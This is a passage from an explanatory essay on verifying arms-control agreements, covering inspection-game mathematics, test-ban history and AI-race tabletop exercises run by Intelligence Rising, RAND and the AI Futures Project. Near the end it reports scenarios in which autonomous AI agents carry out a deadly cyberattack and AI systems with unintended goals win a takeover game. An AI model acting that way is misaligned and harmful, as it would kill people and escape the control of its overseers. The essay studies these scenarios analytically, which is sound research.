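Two of the situations show why refusing access is ambiguous evidence. In one, the country was keeping a construction site secret for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing, but the inspectors couldn't know that without some access. In the other, the inspectors wanted to enter uranium mines owned by a private company. The government had to complete a long legal procedure before it could let them in, and the delay looked just like a cover-up. Meerts notes that an innocent state may be as combative as a guilty one, either because it has other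 secrets or because the accusation offends it.

An exercise in October 2008 came closer to a controlled comparison, because two teams of inspectors worked through the same scenario against the same opponents. The teams had different leaders and quite different working atmospheres, but their final results were very similar. The inspectors' personalities seemed to matter little, though it is hard to be sure with only two teams and a strict timetable set by the organisers.

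The least successful run, in June 2009, also had the most distinguished players. Meerts and a colleague held this short version at a conference in Laxenburg, Austria, with two teams of twelve. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who had chaired the final stage of the real treaty negotiations, led the inspected side. Rebecca Johnson, who directed a British disarmament institute, led the inspectors. The teams had 45 minutes to prepare and 45 minutes to negotiate.

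The organisers had asked the players to avoid procedural discussions, but procedure took up more than half of the time. Everybody recognised this as the strategy of the inspected side, which had no reason to hurry. The inspectors were running out of time and pushed harder, which made the talks more tense. A small group of experts from both teams met separately and agreed on a few important points, but too late to help, and the inspectors left with no substantial results. Meerts concluded that the treaty's rules, at least as they worked in this exercise, leave inspectors too little room to negotiate successfully.

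Some of the failure may come simply from having only forty-five minutes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reported after a student simulation in 2026 that two and a half hours had been far too little to agree even on provisions that nearly everyone had supported at the start. But the deadline in Laxenburg was partly realistic, because the treaty limits how long inspectors may stay. A real government could also use up the time by arguing about procedure.

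## How much inspection does it take to deter cheating, and why do states refuse it?

The teams in the test-ban rehearsals argued over individual site visits. Treaty negotiators must also settle how many visits to allow. Mathematicians have studied how many it takes to deter cheating since the early 1960s, and they often find that a modest number is enough, provided that inspectors usually detect violations and governments act on them. States have still refused inspections, often because inspectors see more than the treaty requires.

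### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping an obligation that it may want to break. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces such models back to about 1961, when most dealt with a ban on nuclear tests. Later models covered the diversion of nuclear material, and then missiles and chemical weapons.

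Suppose a state gains 1 if it cheats without being detected and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. If it complies, it gets 0. Inspectors visit in a share *r* of all periods, and a visit finds cheating with probability *d*. A cheating state is therefore caught with probability *rd*, and its expected payoff from cheating is:

(1 − *rd*) × 1 − *rd* × 4 = 1 − 5*rd*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *rd*, the chance of catching it in a given period, reaches one fifth. If a visit finds cheating half the time, inspectors must visit in at least 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of periods.

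| Chance that a visit finds cheating | Share of periods inspectors must visit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 15% | No share is enough |

In the last row, a state that cheats under constant inspection still expects to gain 0.25. More visits can't help, so the parties need better inspectors or a heavier penalty. If the state lost 9 instead of 4 when caught, a 10% chance of being caught would deter it, and inspectors who detect only 15% of violations could provide that by visiting in two thirds of periods. If the state stood to gain 16 from a successful breakout and still lost only 4 when caught, deterrence would require an 80% chance of being caught, which inspectors who miss half of all violations couldn't provide however often they visited.

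The example also assumes that a state caught cheating always pays the penalty of 4. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence institute, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If governments acted on only half of the violations they found, and the cheat kept its gain the rest of the time, the 40% in the example would rise to 80%. The institute is sceptical of arms control, but its point about enforcement applies to any treaty.

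### Why announcing the inspections helps

The analysis so far assumes that the state knows the inspection rate and believes it. If the state doesn't believe it, each side may have to guess what the other will do. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 for each visit and 5 for each undetected violation, but nothing extra for a violation it finds. If the inspector expects the state to comply, it won't visit, because it would lose 0.5 for nothing. But if the state expects no visit, it cheats.

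In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. A visit saves the inspector 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 on average when the state is cheating, so visiting is worthwhile only if the state cheats at least 20% of the time. The state is willing to cheat only if the inspector visits no more than 40% of the time. The inspector therefore visits in 40% of periods, the state cheats in 20%, and the inspector loses an average of 1 per period.

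A heavier penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this version of the game. If being caught means a loss of 9, the inspector needs to visit only 20% of the time to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state still cheats 20% of the time, because its cheating rate depends on the inspector's payoffs rather than the state's.

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, modeled inspection with and without an inspector that announces its strategy first. When both sides chose simultaneously, there were three possible stable outcomes, none of which guaranteed compliance. When the inspector announced its strategy first and credibly committed to it, it could deter cheating with certainty if its chance of detecting a violation was above a threshold. This generally left both sides better off.

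In the example, an inspector that announces an inspection rate just above 40% but keeps the dates secret suffers no violations. It loses about 0.2 per period from making the visits, instead of losing 1.

The hard part is committing to the inspections. Once the state is complying, every visit finds nothing and looks like a waste of money, so the inspector is tempted to skip some, and the state knows this. Fixing the number of visits by treaty can remove this temptation but creates a different problem.

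### A state that can count

Many proposals give inspectors a quota, such as three visits a year. Dresher's RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) analysed how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. For simplicity, suppose that a visit always finds cheating in the same period, and that the payoffs are still 1 and −4. If the inspector visits in the first period, the state knows that nobody will come in the second, and cheats then. Otherwise, the state knows that a visit is coming in the second period, and complies then.

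Let *p* be the probability of a visit in the first period. A state that cheats at once expects to gain 1 − 5*p*, and one that waits to see whether the visit comes expects to gain *p*. The inspector does best by making these gains equal, so *p* is one sixth and the state expects to gain one sixth either way. The state gains on average from cheating even though inspectors with perfect detection visit in half of all periods, far more than the 20% in the earlier table.

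The state can see when the quota is used up, and then it knows that no more visits are coming. If the inspector instead had a 21% chance of visiting in each period, regardless of past visits, cheating would be completely deterred with fewer than half as many visits on average. The treaty would have to allow a second visit, which would happen about 4% of the time. A state that wants a firm ceiling on visits may refuse even this small chance of a second one.

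*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's model to a state that can cheat repeatedly, for example by stealing nuclear material a little at a time until it has enough for a bomb. Von Stengel found that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so a real inspector, who doesn't know how many thefts it has missed, can still follow it. If the inspector can commit to the schedule in advance, the state complies as long as any inspections remain.

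### When a better test gives a less certain answer

In all these examples, inspectors never accuse an innocent state. Real evidence is seldom that reliable, and false alarms weaken deterrence because they punish compliance as well. Suppose a visit to an innocent state produces a false accusation 10% of the time, with the same loss of 4. A complying state then expects to lose 0.4*r*, and the inspection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 40% to about 48% when *d* is one half. When *d* is one quarter, no inspection rate is enough, because even under constant inspection the state expects to lose 0.25 by cheating and 0.40 by complying.

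Governments have often asked for verification that leaves little room for doubt. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the Reagan administration would seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that this was the wrong goal.

His reasoning starts from a rule of probability. An observer's confidence that the other side has cheated should depend on both the strength of the new evidence and how likely cheating seemed beforehand. A better verification system makes the evidence stronger. But the other side knows this and is less likely to cheat, which makes a sign of guilt more likely to be a mistake.

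In O'Neill's example, a single indicator reads either "guilty" or "innocent", and the observing government doesn't know exactly how tempted the other side is to cheat. He worked out each side's best strategy with a poor indicator and with a better one.

| | Poor indicator | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" when the state has cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" when the state has complied | 20% | 10% |
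| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it cheated, after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The better indicator cuts cheating by more than three quarters, even though its "guilty" readings are right only about half the time. Out of 1,000 cases, about 88 "guilty" readings would come from the 116 states that had cheated, and about 88 would be false alarms from the 884 that had not. After a "guilty" reading, the observer should accuse only about 62% of the time with the better indicator, but always with the poor one.

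In the example, the better indicator also reduces ambiguity overall, but a government would miss this if it considered only how doubtful it felt after an alarm. About three quarters of the poor indicator's readings are "innocent", and each of these leaves guilt and innocence about equally likely. With the better indicator, only "guilty" readings leave that much doubt, and they make up less than a fifth of the total.

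With other payoffs, O'Neill found that a better system can even produce slightly more cheating, 14.3% instead of 12.5%. In that case, the better system mostly avoided false alarms. The observer could be more cautious about accusing, and the other side took advantage. Both sides still preferred the better system. These examples show only that such results are possible, since O'Neill chose the payoffs to produce them and didn't estimate them from any real treaty.

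He also made a more general criticism of how officials measured the quality of verification. In 1979, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale that rated verification by the chance of detecting a violation, with 90% or more counting as "high confidence". An agency could score 100% on that scale by accusing everyone, so a rating should also include the rate of false alarms.

### What people do in the laboratory

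Experimenters have also paid people to play inspection games. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), a worker chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. A worker caught shirking automatically lost the wage.

| Points for employer, worker | Worker works | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
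| **Employer does not inspect** | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

The employer gains 5 points by inspecting a worker who is shirking and loses 15 by inspecting one who isn't, so inspecting is worthwhile only when workers shirk at least 75% of the time. Workers do better by shirking unless the employer inspects at least 75% of the time. In a single game between selfish players, the shirking and inspection rates should therefore both be 75%.

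The 178 participants at the University of Nottingham played in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. In some versions, employers could also spend up to 5 points after each round on a fine or a bonus, and each point spent lowered or raised the worker's earnings by three points. A selfish employer in a single game would use neither, because both cost money, so the predictions stay the same. In the versions with limited discretion, employers could fine or reward only after an inspection.

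| Version | Employers inspected | Workers complied |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a single game | 75% | 25% |
| No fines or bonuses | 70% | 54% |
| Fines, only after an inspection | 56% | 71% |
| Bonuses, only after an inspection | 76% | 71% |
| Fines at any time | 55% | 71% |
| Bonuses at any time | 32% | 85% |

Even without fines or bonuses, workers complied more than twice as often as the single-game calculation predicted. The theory allows for more cooperation when the same two people keep meeting, as states do, so this result doesn't refute it. But that calculation is a poor forecast of how much cheating to expect in a long relationship.

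Fines and bonuses raised compliance equally when employers had to inspect first. Bonuses did better when employers could give them freely, and employers then inspected less than half as often as they did without any incentives. Employers kept the gains from better compliance when they used fines but shared them with employees when they used bonuses. When employers could use both, they relied mainly on bonuses.

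The prospect of a fine seems to have deterred workers more than receiving one did. When employers could fine only after an inspection, 48% of workers who received the maximum fine shirked again in the next round, compared with 50% of those who were caught but not fined. However, employers chose whom to fine, and may have fined the workers most likely to shirk again.

The experiment has two large gaps as evidence about arms control. Employers could tell from their earnings whether the worker had shirked, even without inspecting, so nobody could cheat in secret. Inspections also revealed only whether the worker had worked, so a worker who had not shirked had no reason to mind them.

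### What else do inspectors see?

States do have reasons to object to inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why rivals keep arming when a verified agreement would save both of them money. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove its rival's fear by letting in enough inspectors, so it must have some other reason for not doing so.

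In their model, one state could arm and the other could monitor it. An agreement saves both the costs of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use part of that saving to offer the other better terms. A state caught arming loses those terms. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- The monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the state would rather keep its reward. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
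- The monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively. This is the security requirement.

The payoffs from the inspection game can illustrate how the two conflict. In that game, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reached 20%. Suppose the monitoring state gets a payoff of 3 by honouring the agreement. If it breaks the agreement and exploits what its inspectors have seen, it gets 2 plus an amount that grows with the thoroughness of the monitoring. The last two columns show the payoff from breaking the agreement when each percentage point of detection adds 0.02, because inspections reveal few other secrets, and when it adds 0.1, because they reveal many.

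| Chance of catching a violation | Is cheating deterred? | Payoff from exploiting, few secrets | Payoff from exploiting, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 2.2 | 3 |
| 20% | Yes | 2.4 | 4 |
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 7 |
| 80% | Yes | 3.6 | 10 |

When inspections reveal few secrets, any level of monitoring between 20% and 50% satisfies both sides. When they reveal many secrets, the monitoring state keeps its word only if monitoring is at most 10%. That is too little to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. The inspected state refuses even if it does not intend to cheat.

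Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This conclusion assumes that inspectors could in principle see everything and that a state can't arm very far before the other notices.

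### Palaces, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security organisation that had hidden the programmes and also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

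On captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections posed that danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, the mistake that the designers of the test-ban rehearsals had built into their scenarios.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could tell whether they had. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".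 Britain had guaranteed French security against Germany, and its ministers feared that France would see that the guarantee was worth little.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s suggest that better-designed inspections can reduce the trade-off. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because they moved around on trucks. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, the Americans proposed to watch a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type but would not reveal the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals'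 objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

The evidence for the trade-off is strongest where officials wrote or spoke privately. In a 1951 estimate quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but create a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Saddam's recordings are also private evidence. For the Soviet side, most of the evidence consists of public statements and American guesses about Soviet motives.

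The three cases that Coe and Vaynman studied cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off may have caused only part of that arming, and three cases don't show how often the trade-off blocks agreements elsewhere.

Some governments complain about verification because they don't want the agreement. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that it was never clear how far such concerns reflected a real desire for enforceable agreements and how far they were "a convenient device for prolonging negotiations". Coe and Vaynman's own appendix supports this, reporting that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

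Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off. A neutral third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Better sensors could let states monitor one another from outside, as satellites did for the first agreement on long-range nuclear missiles. Open societies also have fewer secrets for inspectors to find.

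Negotiators can also settle for less than full access. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think access to those bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack, and Iran might have refused any agreement that included it.

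### Three inspections or seven?

All of these problems appeared in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union argued that inspections should be voluntary. *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) reports that after the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union eventually agreed to allow up to three a year. The United States, which had originally asked for between 10 and 20, came down to seven, and neither side would move further.

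The inspection game shows how much the difference between the two offers mattered. If a visit to the site of a real test would find proof half the time, and the other payoffs are as before, inspectors must visit 40% of suspicious tremors. Three visits a year would then be enough for 7 suspicious tremors, and seven visits for 17. With 30 such tremors, inspectors would need 12 visits, more than either offer allowed. In practice they could manage with somewhat fewer, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors instead of picking at random.

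By this calculation, seven visits were better than three only if about 8 to 17 tremors a year remained unexplained. Better seismographs would have reduced that number and made the dispute less important. Some people thought this had already happened. An article in The Harvard Crimson in March 1963 called the American insistence on inspections apparently unwarranted. It quoted a Washington Post report that most neutral delegations met the American position with "flat disbelief". It also recalled that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, had said the previous July that it might become possible to do without on-site international control stations.

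The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep the number of inspections low. According to a secret 1963 paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets were mainly concerned that inspectors travelling around the country might find targets for an American first strike on Soviet weapons. The paper also mentioned a fundamental objection to any outside authority on Soviet soil. But the Soviet Union had accepted inspections under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, where it had no such secrets to protect, which suggests that it did not object to inspection on principle.

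Fear of spying doesn't easily explain why the talks failed over the difference between three inspections and seven, since a government that could tolerate three visits to remote earthquake sites might well have accepted a few more. Brac blames domestic politics as well. Kennedy and Khrushchev both seemed to want agreements, but each faced factions at home that resisted any compromise. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground testing legal.

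## What happens when people play out an AI race?

Several research groups run exercises in which people play governments and AI companies racing to build advanced AI. In the best documented of these, players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. The organisers decide who plays which part, how much time remains and what counts as winning, and those choices explain some of the results, though probably not all.

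### Four teams and a roll of the dice

The AI race game Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what Intelligence Rising's three senior facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams representing the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A typical game has 8 to 12 players. It lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and each turn represents two years.

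In each turn, the teams negotiate. Every team then chooses two policy actions, worded however it likes, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to these choices without seeing one another's, and they can keep them secret. The facilitator works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength. Because a government has only two actions per turn, setting up inspections means giving up another action.

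Teams advance through four levels of AI by doing research. The designers call the highest level radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes every team loses. When a team deploys AI of the highest level, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe.

More than one team often finishes its AI system on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any of the systems proves unsafe. The table shows how this rule affects the odds, using invented probabilities for each roll.

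| Systems deployed | Chance that all are safe, if each is 70% safe | Chance that all are safe, if each is 90% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% |

Four teams that each take a 10% risk together expose the world to a 34% risk, and an agreement to build one system jointly would avoid three of the four rolls. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination. Players may well have learned this from the game, but it follows partly from the rules.

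### Forty-three games from memory

The evidence is mainly what the three facilitators remember. For 17 of the 43 games, they had filled in a form afterwards describing the main events. For the study, each of them separately listed recurring patterns, and they then sorted the lists together in a session led by a colleague who had not facilitated any games. Their findings therefore mostly use words like "few", "often" and "usually" instead of counts.

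The facilitators also helped design the game, and they decide during play what each action leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another facilitator might have judged otherwise, which would have changed the rest of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias.

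The players were not typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. About half the games were in Britain and none was in China. The study also leaves out games from 2023 onwards that used new rules about policies for governing advanced AI. Those rules might have made agreements easier to imagine.

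### Agreements came late or not at all

In most games, governments raced by backing companies. They tended to begin serious negotiations only near the end, when one side was about to reach the highest level, and talks under that pressure usually failed to produce terms both sides could accept. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. In the closing minutes, cyberattacks or military conflict often followed the most hurried deals.

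One obstacle was uncertainty about what the winner would do afterwards. A state whose rival was about to deploy radically transformative AI could see this as a threat to its existence, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to prevent the deployment. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement usually has to guarantee that the losing side keeps its own government and values. But the winner might break this guarantee, since nobody could punish it after a successful breakout. The facilitators think only very robust technical and institutional measures could give the other side confidence. Developers would have to build safeguards into the AI systems, and somebody would have to oversee development to verify this. Rival states would need to cooperate more closely than ever before on their most sensitive technology.

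The US team faces an election every second turn, which the facilitator settles with a weighted dice roll. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing deals. This result depends on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly from one party's president to the other's.

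Blocs almost always followed national lines, whereas economists' coalition models usually start with identical countries that can join any group. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. The US government spent its early turns trying to win over American companies, which often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. American companies acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. These patterns may reflect real differences between the two countries, or only what the players, who were mostly European and American, believed about them.

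Deception was common in most games. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty that bans it from advancing AI capabilities until safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway. Yet players rarely prioritised audits of companies. The facilitators also saw that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber strength, possibly because other teams could see the military buildup.

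Some games went better, and players had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Pausing development before the highest level also often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators' comparison has the same problem as Pilisuk's study of the pairs who disarmed. Groups that built trust early may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the comparison can't show that starting early caused the better endings.

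### Does the defection check produce the cheating?

Intelligence Rising has an optional rule called the defection check. After the parties make an agreement, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be, based on how much effort the parties put into verification.

Under this rule, the facilitator privately asks every party whether it wants to cheat. This may lead some players to defect who would never have thought of it themselves. In a real government, somebody would have to propose cheating, and others would have to approve it, fund it and keep it hidden.

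The facilitators' summary, that there is usually at least one defection, can also make players sound less trustworthy than they were. An agreement led by the United States and China and supported by one company from each has four parties. If each party decides independently and defects with the same probability, at least one defection can be likely even when each party usually keeps the agreement.

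| Chance that a given party defects | At least one defection among two parties | At least one defection among four parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 25% | 44% | 68% |
| 40% | 64% | 87% |

If each of four parties complies about five times out of six, at least one will defect in about half of all agreements. One defector may be enough to restart a race, so the share of broken agreements is still the figure that matters for stability. But it doesn't show that most players were willing to cheat.

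Players also have more reason to defect at the end of the game, when the others have no later round in which to respond, and many of the deals came in the last turns.

The rule also assumes that more effort on verification makes cheating harder, so the games can't show that verification works, only whether players invest in it. The facilitators report that players seldom did, although the two-action limit meant that doing so left less room for other actions. The shortage of agreements is better evidence than the frequency of cheating, because the parties negotiated before anyone asked them whether they wanted to defect.

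### Why did nobody wait?

No team in any of the 43 games chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI risk before they arrived, and companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, so if anything these players should have been unusually willing to wait.

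The rules discouraged waiting, however. Suppose two teams are about to deploy, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. If one team holds back, the chance of a good ending rises from 49% to 70%, but that team gives up the victory it has been working toward for hours. If the game is about to end, the team also has no later turn to finish its safety research and deploy. A real company that waited might lose its lead, but it would still exist the following year.

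The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would be surprised. To their chagrin, they later found that the game's pace was more accurate than their own forecasts. The time pressure that helped spoil the late negotiations was therefore partly artificial at first, but later looked much more realistic.

Some groups paused during development, when rivals could still respond and there was time to use the pause, but none stopped at the last step.

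### What would make American officials seek a deal with China?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, runs a shorter exercise called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, which unfolds in two turns. They play the members of a committee that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

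Since nobody plays China, the participants can't negotiate or break an agreement, but the exercises show what might lead advisers to recommend one. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to an AI race. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

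Participants' recommendations depended mainly on which danger they thought was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI development or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead also favoured a more aggressive response, one quick enough to bypass the government's normal procedures.

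This is the disagreement described near the start, in which a state's estimate of the risk of disaster determines whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The exercise shows that members of a single committee can disagree about that risk even when they see the same intelligence. Nobody assigned these views to the participants, so the exercise is better evidence of what moves people than a game whose script tells a team to be cautious, but it can't show how many real officials hold either view.

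Participants also had to judge whether to believe the claims that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company already had, and they wanted a government able to make such assessments quickly. Predd and colleagues don't describe an agreed way to check China's progress. In this scenario, the information comes from spies and from a company seeking money.

### When nobody knows who attacked

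In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes control of vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. At first nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the four runs took different attitudes to China, and wanted very different responses, depending on whom they suspected.

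| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do about China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Bring China into a broad international coalition |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

Participants thought that the United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for its help. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack.

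Cooperation looks like the right answer in hindsight because the organisers had decided that the culprit was an AI, but the participants did not know this when they made their first recommendations. This suggests that a channel for exchanging facts about incidents could matter a great deal in the first hours, since a mistaken accusation might rule out the response that would work.

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places at the four tables, and analysts filled the rest. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of ten runs with 119 participants, but its scenario involves an AI-designed virus and a pandemic instead of a race.

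In 2026, RAND Europe used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

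The ministers could judge how dangerous FlowGPT was only from what its developer chose to tell them. International cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants asked for international arrangements that were agreed in advance and that governments could activate quickly. They also debated whether to share information about threats only with a few trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

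### When the side that wants a pause is behind

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, runs a tabletop exercise in which one player represents the AI systems. That player draws the AI's goals at random, which can include goals its makers never intended. One participant has described playing two very different versions.

In one version, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both an AI takeover and American dominance in AI unacceptable, while the other players behaved roughly as the organisers expected them to in reality. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

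The participant's explanation is that China had little to offer. The United States had more computing power and more influence, so its alternative to a deal was to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

A simple calculation shows why the leading state's view of takeover risk matters so much. Suppose that, if no AI takeover occurs, the leader wins a race 80% of the time and its rival wins 20% of the time. Winning is worth 100, and a takeover leaves both with nothing. A pause removes the risk and lets the two sides divide the 100 by agreement. A leader that sees a 50% risk of takeover expects 40 from racing, so it should accept an equal split. A leader that sees a 10% risk expects 72, so it should refuse one. The rival expects only 10 from racing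 at a 50% risk and 18 at a 10% risk, so it should accept any share above 18 in either case.

In this example, the two sides could still agree when only the rival is worried, because a split of 75 to 25 would be better for both than racing. But China's instructions in the second exercise were to treat American dominance as unacceptable, and such a deal would look a lot like American dominance. The instructions may therefore have ruled out the only agreement the United States would have accepted.

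China also had little time, because the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived. One person who helped run the exercise thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. During the game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan's chip factories even more important, because each month's new chips were now a larger share of the total.

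Each exercise was run only once, with different briefs and possibly different players, so comparing them can't prove that it matters which side asks for a pause. Meerts's five groups of diplomats reached different outcomes even with identical instructions. The argument about bargaining power is plausible without the two exercises, which mainly illustrate it.

### What did the organisers decide in advance?

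The exercises agree on several points, but they differ in what the players were able to do.

| Exercise | Runs described | Who represents China | Could the sides make a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A government team and usually a company team | Yes |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Nobody | No |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Nobody | No |
| RAND Europe's exercises | 3 | Nobody | No |
| AI Futures | 2 | Players, with instructions that vary | Yes |

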